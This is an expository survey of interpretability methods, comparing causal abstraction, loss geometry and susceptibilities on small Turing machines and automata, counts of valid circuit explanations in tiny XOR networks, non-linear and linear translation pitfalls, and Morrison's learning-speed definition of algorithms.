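Causal abstraction and the theory based on linear logic are both about what would happen if something inside a computation were different. For the one-bit programs that always return 0, they use the same facts. If each read of x is a separate variable in a causal model, an error syndrome corresponds to a hard intervention on the reads, and the slope at zero noise is the number of single-read interventions that change the answer.

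The theories use these facts differently. Causal abstraction compares each result with the prediction of a named algorithm, so a successful match shows what an internal value stands for. The derivative adds up the harmful errors, which requires no matching algorithm but gives no information about what a program's internal values mean.

Once Murfet and Troiani move the errors into a machine's code, the errors change the rules that produce the machine's states. An interchange intervention leaves those rules alone and replaces a state during one run. In a neural network, the errors correspond to changing a weight, which affects every input that uses it, and the intervention corresponds to overwriting an activation.

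Suppose we change the third output weight of the XNOR network from −0.99 to −1.01. When only the first pair of inputs differs, the output becomes max(0, 1 − 1.01) = 0 instead of 0.01, so the network is wrong on a quarter of the inputs made of 0s and 1s. A network with −0.5 in place of both −0.99s would still be correct on these inputs after the same small change. Before these changes, both networks match the comparison algorithm equally well on these inputs, with the same groups of units and the same translation. Interventions on their first-layer activations can't show that one is much more fragile than the other.

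This matters for predicting the effects of further training, which changes the weights. Geiger and colleagues list such predictions among the things people want from an explanation, but acknowledge that making them will generally require some account of how the system learns. A match between an algorithm and a network's present states doesn't provide such an account.

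## Tests on small machines whose algorithm is known

A trained network comes without a description of its algorithm, so researchers have nothing to check their claims about the algorithm against. A Turing machine's table is such a description. Researchers can follow the table on an input, see which rows the machine uses, and compare this with the shape of the loss around the machine's code. If loss geometry missed a known difference between two small tables, it would be hard to trust on a network with billions of weights. A success is weaker evidence than a failure, because researchers who already know the tables can choose which differences to look for.

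### A machine that looks for an A

Murfet and Troiani work through one machine by hand. The task, called detectA, is to accept a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. The machine starts in the state "reject" with its head on the first symbol. It always writes back the symbol it has just read, so the tape never changes. Its code has one row for each pair of symbol and state, such as (A, reject), and the six rows have these effects:

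| State | Reading a blank | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reject" | keeps its state, head still | changes to "accept", head still | keeps its state, head moves right |
| "accept" | keeps its state, head still | keeps its state, head still | keeps its state, head still |

They run it for two steps on the inputs A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB, which they treat as equally likely. Like the odd-or-even machine, it has six rows and 30 possible errors. For each error and each input, they count the single misreads that change the final answer. For 24 of the 30 errors, this count is zero on every input.

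One of the harmless errors is to write B instead of A in the row (A, reject). On the input A, the machine then writes B, switches to "accept" and stays where it is. In the second step it reads B in the state "accept", and the row (B, accept) keeps it in that state, so the answer is still right. An error in the row (B, accept) that gives "reject" as the next state is also harmless on its own, because the machine normally never uses that row. But the two errors together make the machine reject the input A. Pairs like this affect only higher derivatives of H, not the Hessian.

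One harmful error is reading "reject" as the next state in the row (A, accept). On input A, the first step takes the machine to "accept", as it should. The second step uses the faulty row and ends in "reject", and no later step can correct this. The same happens on AB and AA.

The six harmful errors have these counts:

| Row | Error | A | AB | AA | B | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, accept) | next state "reject" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
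| (A, reject) | next state "reject" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (blank, reject) | next state "accept" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (B, reject) | next state "accept" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (B, reject) | stays | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (B, reject) | moves left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each line is an influence function, and the Hessian follows from their products. The first error matters only on inputs that begin with A, and the other five only on inputs that begin with B. The Hessian entries linking the first error to the others are therefore zero, the pattern that separate control paths produce.

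Three of the six lines are non-zero only on BA, so they are multiples of one another. That leaves four independent lines, and the Hessian has rank 4, meaning that H curves in only four of the 30 directions. With only six inputs, the rank couldn't have been higher than six, so this result is less remarkable than Murfet and Troiani find it. Which errors matter is more informative than the rank, and they are the ones a reader of the table would expect.

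### Errors that offset each other

The Hessian has 26 flat dimensions. The harmless errors account for 24 of them, and the three errors that matter only on the input BA account for the other two. To accept BA, the machine has to move right, past the B, and then switch to "accept" on the A, so a misread at either point can make it miss the A.

If the probability of staying on the B rises by 0.001, the probability of a wrong answer on BA rises by about 0.002, because two different misreads of this kind are harmful. Lowering the probability of the next-state error in (A, reject) by 0.002 would cancel this. Lowering that error's probability by 0.001 would cancel a rise of 0.001 in the probability of moving left. H doesn't curve along either combination of changes.

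No actual noisy code lies in these two directions, because every error has probability zero at the correct code and a probability can't fall below zero. Murfet and Troiani acknowledge this but still regard the two directions as a sign of structure. That seems fair, since the entries offset each other only because the machine needs both to get BA right.

The factor of two arises because the universal machine computes the current symbol afresh for each row it compares. If it misreads the symbol as B when comparing the row (A, reject), it misses the row it needs. If it makes this mistake at the row (B, reject), it finds a false match and overwrites "accept" with "reject". Moving left puts the head on a blank, which causes the first problem but not the second. A universal machine that computed the symbol only once per step would have one harmful misread for each error. The rank would still be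 4, but the errors would offset each other one for one.

### Two machines for one task

The detectA task comes from *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021), where a random search through noisy codes also found a second machine for the task. When this machine finds an A, it erases the letter, switches to "accept" and moves left.

Murfet and Troiani compare the two machines for a single error, the wrong next state in (A, reject). In both machines, exactly one misread of this kind is harmful, and only on BA. H therefore has the same second derivative in that direction for both, 1/3, and if no other error is allowed, both have λ = 1/2. Because the curvature is equal, this comparison gives no evidence that loss geometry can separate the two algorithms. Murfet and Troiani say the curvature is equal because the differences between the machines are irrelevant to this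 entry.

Another entry separates the two machines. On an input that begins with A, the first machine stays on the A and uses the row (A, accept) in its second step. The second machine has moved left onto a blank, so it uses (blank, accept), and it never reaches (A, accept) within two steps. H must therefore curve in the direction of a next-state error in (A, accept) for the first machine and be flat in that direction for the second. But this difference only shows which rows each machine uses. Murfet and Troiani carry out the full calculation only for the first machine.

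The 2021 paper also estimated learning coefficients by sampling. For the task of checking whether a string has as many As as Bs, the estimates range from about 3.9 to 4.4. These estimates are for the whole task, so they can't be used to compare two machines that solve it.

### 38,019 automata that pass the same test

*Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) compares thousands of machines that give the same answers. Each input consists either of As and Bs or of 0s and 1s, and the machine should accept it if it contains an A or a 0. The machines are finite automata, which never write and always move right, so each entry in the transition table gives only the next state. Each machine has five states: a start state, "accept", "reject", and two intermediate states, s₁ and s₂. A machine that reaches "accept" or "reject" stays there.

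That leaves 15 entries to choose, one for each combination of the other three states with the five symbols (including the blank). Each entry has five possible values, which makes about 30.5 billion tables. The test runs each table for five steps on each of the 28 permitted strings of one to three symbols. 18,980,499 tables give the right answer every time. Many differ only in entries that they never use on these strings. Snikkers and colleagues set every unused entry to "keep the current state", which reduces the number to 38,019.

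In one of these machines, M₁, only accepted strings pass through s₁ and only rejected strings pass through s₂. In another, M₄, both accepted and rejected strings pass through each of these states, and the accepted string BBA visits both. M₁ is path-separable, meaning that we can divide all the states except the start state into an accepting side and a rejecting side so that no run enters the wrong side.

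A path-separable machine must stay in the start state while it reads Bs, and the same goes for 1s. The string B must end in "reject" and BA in "accept", but the two runs are identical through the first B. If that B took the machine out of the start state, an accepted and a rejected run would share the next state.

### Susceptibilities

To detect such differences, Snikkers and colleagues use susceptibilities, which Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, adapted from statistical physics to study language models. For an automaton, a susceptibility concerns one entry of the table and one input string x. Its definition has three parts:

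1. Noisy codes near the machine get weights proportional to exp(−βH(w)) times a prior that favours codes close to the machine. The number β acts like an amount of data, and is 30 in most of the experiments.
2. The measured quantity φ is the loss when only the chosen entry is noisy and all the others have their correct values.
3. The distribution of inputs then shifts slightly towards x. This changes H, and with it the weights and the average of φ.

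The susceptibility χ is the rate at which the average of φ changes, divided by β. It can also be written without the shift, as

χ = −Cov(φ, P(x, w)² − H(w)),

where P(x, w) is again the probability of a wrong answer on x, and Cov is the covariance over the weighted noisy codes. Researchers can therefore estimate all the susceptibilities by sampling noisy codes, without changing the inputs.

If χ is negative, giving x more weight lowers the expected loss from errors in the chosen entry. This happens when x exposes those errors, because the weights then shift towards codes that make fewer of them. With 28 strings and 15 entries, each machine has a matrix of 420 susceptibilities. A susceptibility averages over a neighbourhood of codes, so it also responds to combinations of errors, whereas an influence function describes only the effect of single errors at the correct code.

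### Separate paths give low rank

Some blocks of this matrix pair accepted strings with entries on the rejecting side, or rejected strings with entries on the accepting side. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* proves in its first theorem that each of these blocks has rank at most 2 if the machine is path-separable. This means that at most two of a block's columns are linearly independent, where each column belongs to one entry of the table.

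The proof is short. Take an accepted string x and an entry for a state on the rejecting side. The run on x never visits that state, so if only this entry is noisy, the answer on x is always right. The product of φ and P(x, w)² therefore averages to zero, and the covariance reduces to

χ = (average of φ) × (average of P(x, w)²) + Cov(φ, H).

Only the average of P(x, w)² depends on the string, and the other two quantities depend only on the entry. Every column of the block is therefore a multiple of one fixed column plus a constant, so at most two columns are linearly independent.

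The table gives the estimated ranks for four machines. There are four ways to assign s₁ and s₂ to the two sides. When both states are on the same side, one block is empty, so there is only one rank. Bold marks the divisions that separate the machine's paths.

| Machine | s₁ accepting, s₂ rejecting | s₂ accepting, s₁ rejecting | Both accepting | Both rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | **1 and 2** | 5 and 1 | 3 | 6 |
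| M₂ | 1 and 2 | 5 and 1 | **2** | 6 |
| M₃ | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 6 | 6 |
| M₄ | 4 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 6 | 6 |

M₁ and M₄ give the same answers on all 28 strings, but M₁ has a division with ranks 1 and 2, while M₄ exceeds the bound of 2 under every division. This shows much better than the detectA comparison that loss geometry can distinguish two algorithms for the same function.

The theorem shows that separate paths imply low rank, but it doesn't show the converse. Low rank under one division doesn't guarantee that the division separates the paths. M₂, for example, has ranks 1 and 2 under the first division, which doesn't separate its paths, but it is still path-separable because another division does. Snikkers and colleagues therefore look for the best of the four divisions for each machine. Among the 38,019 machines, a division with no rank above 2 exists exactly when the machine is path-separable.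 The researchers haven't proved this converse, so it might fail for other tasks or larger machines.

Low estimated ranks for path-separable machines mostly confirm that the code works. The same algebra applies to the estimates as to the true values, so the estimated ranks would stay within the bound even with very few samples. The high ranks of the other machines are real findings. Sampling noise could in principle raise a rank, but it is unlikely to have done so here. In a block of rank 2, the third singular value, which measures how far the columns are from all being combinations of just two, is zero apart from rounding. In the blocks above the bound, its median is about half the size of the largest singular value.

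### One routine or two copies

The second theorem is about symmetry. Swapping A with 0 and B with 1 doesn't change the task, but machines can differ in how they handle the two alphabets. M₁ treats A exactly like 0 and B like 1. M₃ first detects which alphabet the string uses, then runs one of two copies of the same routine, one in s₁ and the other in s₂. Swapping the symbols in M₃'s table changes the table, and swapping s₁ with s₂ as well restores it.

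Snikkers and colleagues prove that if relabelling the symbols and states leaves a machine's table unchanged, then the susceptibility for a string and an entry equals the susceptibility for the relabelled string and entry. This holds because relabelling every noisy code near the machine does not change the loss function. The result also requires a symmetric prior and input distribution, and a universal machine that treats relabelled codes alike.

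They measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far an estimated matrix departs from a symmetry. For M₁, swapping only the symbols gives 0.040, and swapping the states as well gives 0.297. For M₃, swapping only the symbols gives 0.253, and swapping both gives 0.016. The susceptibilities can therefore distinguish a single routine for both alphabets from two copies of a routine.

The universal machine from the detectA calculation doesn't meet the theorem's last condition, because its response to errors depends on the order of the rows in the table. Snikkers and colleagues built a second universal machine that meets the condition and looks up the symbol and state only once per step. They used the second for the five example machines and the first for most of the work on all 38,019 machines, where the symmetries still appear approximately. When they repeated the main measurements with the second, the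 link between low rank and path separation again held without exception, and the median departure from the symbol swap was 0.015 for machines with that symmetry and 0.183 for the rest.

A definition should not depend on arbitrary encoding choices, a requirement the theory itself doesn't meet for Turing machines. The agreement between the two universal machines is encouraging on this point, but the machines are closely related, and both simulate an automaton by scanning its table row by row. Their agreement is little evidence about a universal machine that works very differently.

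### A map of the machines

A machine's 420 susceptibilities can be treated as a point in 420-dimensional space. Snikkers and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The first component correlates at −0.97 with how badly a machine violates path separation, measured as the share of intermediate steps in its runs that fall on the wrong side under the best division. It also correlates at 0.84 with the average time a machine takes to reach "accept" or "reject".

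The second and third components correspond to the symmetries. Swapping the symbols in a machine's table reverses the sign of its third component, and swapping both symbols and intermediate states reverses the sign of its second. After the corresponding reflection, a machine's position in the plane of these two components was a median distance of 0.06 or 0.07 from that of the relabelled machine, depending on the swap. The median distance between two random machines is 1.42.

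They also plotted the machines in two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. The path-separable machines form a large, separate cluster. UMAP can create clusters that don't exist in the original data, so they checked this one by training a linear classifier directly on the 420 numbers. The classifier correctly sorted all 38,019 machines into path-separable and not when tested on machines left out of its training. With shuffled labels, it did no better than chance.

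By trial and error, Snikkers and colleagues then found a short list of questions about a machine's table whose answers account for most of the clusters. The main division depends on whether the machine waits in the start state on both B and 1, which is what path separation requires. A smaller group is distinguished by whether both intermediate states lead to "accept" on a blank. More clusters appear at β = 1,000, where the weights concentrate on codes with very low loss.

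The accuracy of the individual susceptibilities is less certain. On one machine, they compared their sampling method with a slower, established one, using a score that is 1 when both find the same pattern of similarity between inputs. The score was at least 0.988 with a milder prior, but only 0.49 with the prior used in the experiments. They don't consider the comparison informative for that prior, because the established method has trouble with it and may have caused the low score. Still, no second method has confirmed the values. This problem is unlikely to affect the rank results because the gap between the two groups of machines is so wide.

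### An error that the Hessian misses

Snikkers and colleagues also construct the simplest case they can in which susceptibilities reveal something the Hessian doesn't. The machine has a "reject" state, where it starts, and an "accept" state, which it never leaves. Reading an A or a blank takes it to "accept". The inputs are strings of one to T As, and each run lasts T steps, so every string except the longest leaves at least one blank to read at the end. The only possible error is that when the machine reads an A, it stays in "reject" with probability w.

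With T = 3, the strings are A, AA and AAA. On A and AA, a blank always takes the machine to "accept" in the end, whatever errors came before. On AAA, the answer is wrong only if all three reads fail, which has probability w³. If the strings are equally likely, H = w⁶/3. Its second derivative at w = 0 is zero, so the Hessian is the same as it would be if the error never affected the answer.

The susceptibilities are nonzero, and for large β they are approximately 1/(6β²) for A and AA, and −1/(3β²) for AAA. Giving AAA more weight penalizes errors more heavily, so the noisy codes concentrate closer to the correct one and the expected loss falls. Giving A or AA more weight takes weight away from AAA and has the opposite effect. The negative sign therefore identifies AAA as the string that exposes the fault.

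The local learning coefficient λ is also sensitive to the error. Here λ = 1/(2T) = 1/6, whereas a direction with no effect would add nothing to λ. But λ is a single number for the whole neighbourhood, so it gives no information about individual strings. For contrast, Snikkers and colleagues add a second kind of error, in which the machine writes the wrong symbol on a square the head never returns to. The susceptibilities for this second kind are exactly zero for every string, while the Hessian is zero for both kinds.

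In the same example, H and the susceptibilities depend on the length of the run. If the machine ran for four steps instead of three on the same strings, every run would end with a blank, which would repair every error. H would then be zero for all w, and the susceptibilities would also be zero, although the table is the same.

### Predicting an untested string

The 38,019 automata compute the same function only on the 28 test strings. No automaton can handle every permitted string in five steps, because it would not reach an A in sixth place. The automata can give different outputs even on BBBA, which is only one symbol longer than the longest test strings.

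One possible automaton uses its states to count Bs. The first B takes it to s₁, the second to s₂ and the third to "reject". An A takes it to "accept" from the start state, s₁ or s₂, and a blank takes it to "reject". If it treats 1 like B and 0 like A, it answers all 28 strings correctly. But it wrongly rejects BBBA, because the third B makes it reject before it reaches the A. A path-separable machine stays in the start state through all three Bs and then treats the A as if it came first, so it accepts BBBA if given enough steps.

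In this case, knowing something about a machine's structure supports a prediction about a new input. Someone who knew only the susceptibilities would have to infer path separation from low rank, which relies on the unproved converse. High rank would leave the answer open, because an automaton that moves to s₁ on the first B and waits there for an A isn't path-separable either, but it gets BBBA right. The experiments compare the machines only on the 28 strings, so they don't test such predictions.

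The machines are also very small. Each has 15 noisy entries, and the 28 strings are few enough for a computer to calculate the loss exactly. One round of sampling for all 38,019 took a median of 3.3 hours on a single graphics card, and Snikkers and colleagues consider this impractical for all 18,980,499 correct tables.

A more serious limitation for interpretability is that they knew what to look for. They defined path separation and the relabelling symmetries first, and then proved how each affects the susceptibilities. The clusters appeared without labels, but explaining them meant trying different questions about the machines' tables until some of the answers matched the clusters. This method can't be used on a neural network, because it has no such table.

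## Tests on small neural networks: how many algorithms fit

If a neural network is small enough, a computer can list its circuits and many possible algorithms for its task, and test them all. The more of them that pass, the weaker the evidence a pass gives that the network implements a particular algorithm.

Networks trained on the same task can learn different algorithms, so there is a real difference for a test to detect. *The Clock and the Pizza* studies modular addition, which adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number, as a clock does with hours. Small changes to the training settings or starting weights led networks to learn qualitatively different algorithms on the same data, and some networks learned several in parallel.

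### Every circuit in an XOR network

Maxime Méloux and three co-workers ran such a search in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained networks with two inputs, two small hidden layers and one output to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They then applied the two strategies researchers use on larger networks.

The circuit-first strategy has two steps:

1. List every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output. Run each part alone, with everything else removed, and keep it if it always gives the right answer.
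2. Go through each surviving circuit layer by layer and assign a logic gate, such as AND or NOR, to every unit. A cutoff divides the unit's activations into 0s and 1s, and the gate must produce these values from the values of the units that feed into it.

The algorithm-first strategy starts with formulas that compute XOR using AND, OR and NOT. It tests every way to match a formula's intermediate values to groups of units, and keeps the matches with 100% interchange intervention accuracy.

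In a network with three units per hidden layer, 85 circuits gave the right answer every time. They averaged 535.8 interpretations each, for a total of about 45,500. In the algorithm-first search on this network, Méloux and colleagues tried only two formulas. Both passed, with 159 perfect matches in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

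Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer valid descriptions, though the decline stopped at about four gates. Training to a much lower loss slightly reduced the number of algorithms that passed. Some untrained networks that happened to compute a gate also had more than one valid description.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It had 784 inputs and two layers of 128 units, followed by three layers of three units and an output. They could not list all its circuits, but they found 3,209 that worked perfectly in the small section at the end. Each of these can be joined to the entire earlier section, so the full network also has at least 3,209 circuits that work perfectly.

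### Why the counts are so large

Many of these descriptions differ less than one might expect from the totals. Méloux and colleagues print all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network, which had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. The first two interpretations agree on every unit except the output, which reads two units, p and q. Unit p is 1 when the inputs match, and q is 1 unless both inputs are 1. The output computes "not p" in the first interpretation and "q and not p" in the second.

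| Run | p | q | "not p" | "q and not p" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Input (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input (0, 1), with q copied from (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two interpretations disagree only when p and q are both 0, which never happens in an ordinary run. An interchange intervention produces this case, as the last row shows, and would rule out at least one of the interpretations. The circuit-first search makes no interventions, so it keeps both.

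That search also checks only whether a circuit works by itself. It doesn't apply the completeness and minimality criteria from the GPT-2 study, so it can count the same working circuit again with unnecessary components added.

The algorithm-first search, which does intervene, leaves far fewer candidates. In the standard set-up, the average network had 107,000 circuit interpretations but only 2.7 algorithms that matched perfectly, in about ten places. The gap is partly due to the search covering just 56 formulas.

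Even those algorithms can be closely related. In the network with 59 circuits, four of the 56 formulas passed. One computes "A or B" and "not both", then joins them with AND. Another computes "neither" and "both", joins them with OR, and negates the result. These two are the same procedure with the labels 0 and 1 swapped, and they match the same units. The other two first compute XOR in this way, then check again that at least one input is 1. They also differ from each other only in their labels.

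It is still unclear whether the network makes the redundant check, and which of two similar units holds "A or B". Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. That is reasonable if the aim is to locate a mechanism, but both explanations describe the same algorithm. Whether the network makes the redundant check does affect which algorithm it implements, and interventions did not settle that question.

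### A translation that fits any algorithm

The XOR search matched variables to groups of units directly. If researchers may first recode the activations in any reversible way, far more algorithms pass. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can.
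2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit per layer to spare.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof builds a translation that works like a lookup table. Suppose a layer has three units, and we recode its activations so that those for input number 7 become (7, 7, 7) and those for input number 12 become (12, 12, 12). This is possible because no two inputs share activations. Each coordinate now identifies the input, so any coordinate can stand for any variable the algorithm computes from that input.

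Let the first coordinate stand for such a variable. Copying it from a run on input 12 into a run on input 7 gives (12, 7, 7). This combination never occurs in an ordinary run, so we can choose where the translation sends it. From the numbers 12 and 7, we can work out what the algorithm would answer after the same intervention. We choose activations that make the rest of the network give this answer, and have the translation send (12, 7, 7) to them. Infinitely many activations lead to each answer, so we can give each combination its own and keep the translation reversible.

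The intervention now has the predicted effect because someone ran the algorithm while building the translation. The network only has to turn the chosen activations into an answer.

The small XNOR network does not have this problem because it breaks the second condition. It gives some different inputs identical hidden activations, so the rival algorithm fails under every translation. Trained networks seem to discard less information. Sutter and colleagues ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a network trained on a similar comparison task and found no two with the same activations. They also prove that transformers with random starting weights almost surely meet the second condition, ignoring rounding.

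### Untrained networks that pass

The theorem shows that a translation exists, but it doesn't show that anyone can find it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn three kinds of translation. The simplest matched variables to individual units, the second used rotations and reflections, and the third used reversible neural networks, which can learn complicated non-linear recodings.

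Their first network had three layers of 16 units and was over 99% accurate at judging whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. With linear translations, the match to the comparison procedure was good in early layers but much worse in the third. With non-linear translations, it was nearly perfect in all three. A researcher who used only linear translations might have concluded that the third layer no longer holds the two comparisons. The most flexible translation scored over 80% even on a network with random weights.

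One algorithm, which copies the first object unchanged and does everything else in a final step, scored only about 50% with all three kinds of translation. The theorem covers this algorithm too, so Sutter and colleagues looked for the reason. When they trained the non-linear translation on only 1,000 examples, it could memorise them and scored over 99% on them, but with 1,280,000 it never got above 55%, even on the training examples.

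The next test used Pythia, a family of language models, and a version of the name-completion task from the GPT-2 study. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet the non-linear translations reached 100% on untrained models of every size.

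An untrained model can't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It also doesn't meet the definition of causal abstraction, which covers ordinary runs as well as interventions. The result shows that interchange intervention accuracy can be misleading as a score. If almost every test mixes two different inputs, a flexible translation can produce the right answers after an intervention, even though the model gets them wrong without one.

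### Testing the translation on new inputs

In the experiment with names, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with separate sets of names for training and testing. On the untrained 410-million-parameter model, even the complex translations now failed. On the trained model, the non-linear translation still scored 100% and the linear one did reasonably well.

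This is the most convincing reply to the theorem, because a lookup table has no entries for new inputs. But its strength depends on how new the test inputs are, as the first version of the experiment shows. It also doesn't work for the XOR networks, whose two inputs have only four combinations apart from noise, so there is no untested case on which the surviving algorithms could disagree.

### Restricting the translation

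Another reply is to allow only linear translations, which are too simple to contain a large lookup table. This blocks the proof, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a linear translation can still make a network appear to follow a rule that it doesn't follow.

Their thought experiment uses a language model that chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. They add one unit that records whether the subject is a man or a woman, and connect it to nothing, so the model's behaviour can't change. They then consider the false rule that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are".

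Suppose the extra unit is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and the model's own number coordinate is −0.5 for both words because both are singular. Suppose also that the model writes "are" when the number coordinate is positive. We rotate the two axes by 45 degrees and treat the diagonal as the gender variable. The two coordinates add up to −1.5 for "man" and 0.5 for "woman", so copying the diagonal value from "woman" to "man" raises the sum by 2, or each coordinate by 1. The number coordinate rises from −0.5 to 0.5, and the model writes "are", as the false rule predicts. Copying the value from "man" to "woman" leaves "is" in place, which also fits the rule.

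The trick combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with another that steers the output, and it works even if the model never connects the two. *Parasite Features* calls this combination a parasite feature. In experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, distributed alignment search found such features using linear translations only slightly more flexible than rotations.

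Testing on new inputs may not help, because the translation will also work for "king" and "queen" if the extra unit records their gender correctly. In this example, an ordinary run exposes the mistake because the model continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is". A false rule that gives the right answers in ordinary runs would be harder to catch.

One could require the two directions to be connected in the model's own computation, but this condition still needs a precise definition. *Parasite Features* treats the lack of such a connection as part of the definition, but acknowledges that it is hard to say exactly what it means for two directions in a neural network to operate independently.

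### Counting the cost of the translation

One could allow complex translations but penalize their complexity. A simple translation with 95% accuracy might then be better evidence than a complicated one with 100%. The Pythia experiments give this idea some support. An eight-layer translation fitted the 410-million-parameter model almost perfectly at every stage of training. Translations with one or two layers reached a perfect match only later, and the linear translation's score rose roughly in step with the model's own performance.

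But nobody knows how to weigh a translation's accuracy against its complexity. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers faced the same problem with probes, small models trained to read information from activations, and proposed several solutions without settling on one. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust the linear results but say they can't justify this formally. The linear translation sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the translation itself may have learned part of the task.

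A related approach limits how much a translation may magnify activations, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* does for the linear maps it uses to compare networks. The limit would prevent a translation from magnifying a weak trace of information that the network does not use. It would not exclude the parasite feature above, because a rotation does not magnify activations.

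### Accepting several descriptions

A network may have several correct descriptions. Some of this variety is harmless. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that an exact match between a network and an algorithm still holds after a reversible recoding of the network's variables, so one match always implies others. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different entities but make the same predictions. On this view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network.

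This works as long as the descriptions agree wherever someone relies on them. Exchanging 0 and 1 in an XOR formula changes no prediction. But "not p" and "q and not p" disagree after an intervention, so a researcher who has tested neither under that intervention shouldn't report one of them as the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that choosing the simplest candidate solves the problem, since it would mean rejecting an entirely different explanation just because it has one extra component.

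### Networks compiled from known programs

Researchers can test methods for finding circuits on networks made to implement a known algorithm. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, translates programs in a small language called RASP into the weights of a transformer. InterpBench, a benchmark from 2024, instead trains transformers until the effects of interventions on them match those in a chosen algorithm, which gives weights more like those of ordinary networks. A method fails if it misses a component that the algorithm needs.

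A result is harder to interpret when the method finds a different program from the intended one. Compiling a network from one program doesn't make that program the only one that fits. Cajal's compiler, for instance, can turn different programs into the same weights, so a method that reports one of them for a network compiled from another has made no mistake about the network. The theorem about translations also doesn't depend on where the weights came from, so it applies to any compiled network that meets its conditions.

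Training a network to match a chosen algorithm ensures that this algorithm passes the test, but other algorithms may still pass too. Ruling them out would require searching for them, as Méloux and colleagues did, which is feasible only for tiny networks.

### Algorithms as learning speed

All these tests look for an algorithm's steps inside the network. The philosopher John Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, proposes instead that how quickly a network learns other mappings from inputs to outputs determines which algorithm it implements. On his account, an algorithm has adjustable parts, and a new mapping takes longer to learn if more of them have to change.

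Morrison's example is a network that has learned to turn 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10. It might double the input and then add 2, or add 1 and then double the result.

| Algorithm | To learn 4x + 2 | To learn 4x + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x + 2 | One change, to 4x + 2 | Two changes, to 4x + 4 |
| 2(x + 1) | Two changes, to 4(x + ½) | One change, to 4(x + 1) |

A network that uses the first algorithm should therefore learn 4x + 2 faster, and one that uses the second should learn 4x + 4 faster. A network that had memorised the four answers would have to change all of them for either task, so it should learn neither task faster than the other.

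Morrison trained two networks on 2x + 2 that differed only in their starting weights, then retrained copies of each on six new mappings. One network learned 4x + 4, 8x + 8 and 12x + 12 faster, while the other learned 4x + 2, 8x + 2 and 12x + 2 faster. Morrison concludes that the first network doesn't implement 2x + 2 but might implement 2(x + 1), and that the second doesn't implement 2(x + 1) but might implement 2x + 2.

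In 2025, Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters repeated the test with 100 networks and six pairs of new mappings (*Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*). They assigned an algorithm to a network if, in at least five of the six pairs, the network learned the mapping favoured by that algorithm faster than the other mapping. They assigned 2x + 2 to 13 networks, 2(x + 1) to 54, and neither to 33. If each pair were a coin toss, about 22 of the 100 networks would be assigned an algorithm by chance, and the probability of 67 or more would be below one in ten trillion.

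The pairs are not independent, though, because a network that learns 4x + 4 faster than 4x + 2 may learn 8x + 8 faster than 8x + 2 for the same reason. The calculation shows that the networks consistently learn some kinds of expression faster than others, but not that the difference comes from two algorithms.

Other methods barely detected the difference. The two groups performed equally well on inputs inside and far outside the training range, and their activations were about as similar between groups as within them. A linear decoder recovered both x + 1 and 2x perfectly from every hidden layer. Morrison and colleagues take this as evidence that measuring learning speed reveals something that searching for parts misses.

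Interchange interventions can't separate these two algorithms even in principle. Each has one intermediate value, which determines the output. If we replace it with the value from another run, both algorithms predict that run's answer. The values x + 1 and 2x also determine each other, so activations that stand for one can stand for the other equally well. Under causal abstraction, the two algorithms differ only in how the intermediate value is labeled, but under the learning-speed definition they are different algorithms.

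The number of changes also depends on how one writes the algorithm. If we write 2(x + 1) as 2(1x + 1), changing the 1 before the x to 2 gives 2(2x + 1), which equals 4x + 2, so the algorithm that supposedly needed two changes now needs one. The count connects a learning speed to a particular algorithm, so this would still be a problem if Morrison replied that only the network's actual learning speed matters. The definition therefore has trouble with the requirement about arbitrary encoding choices.

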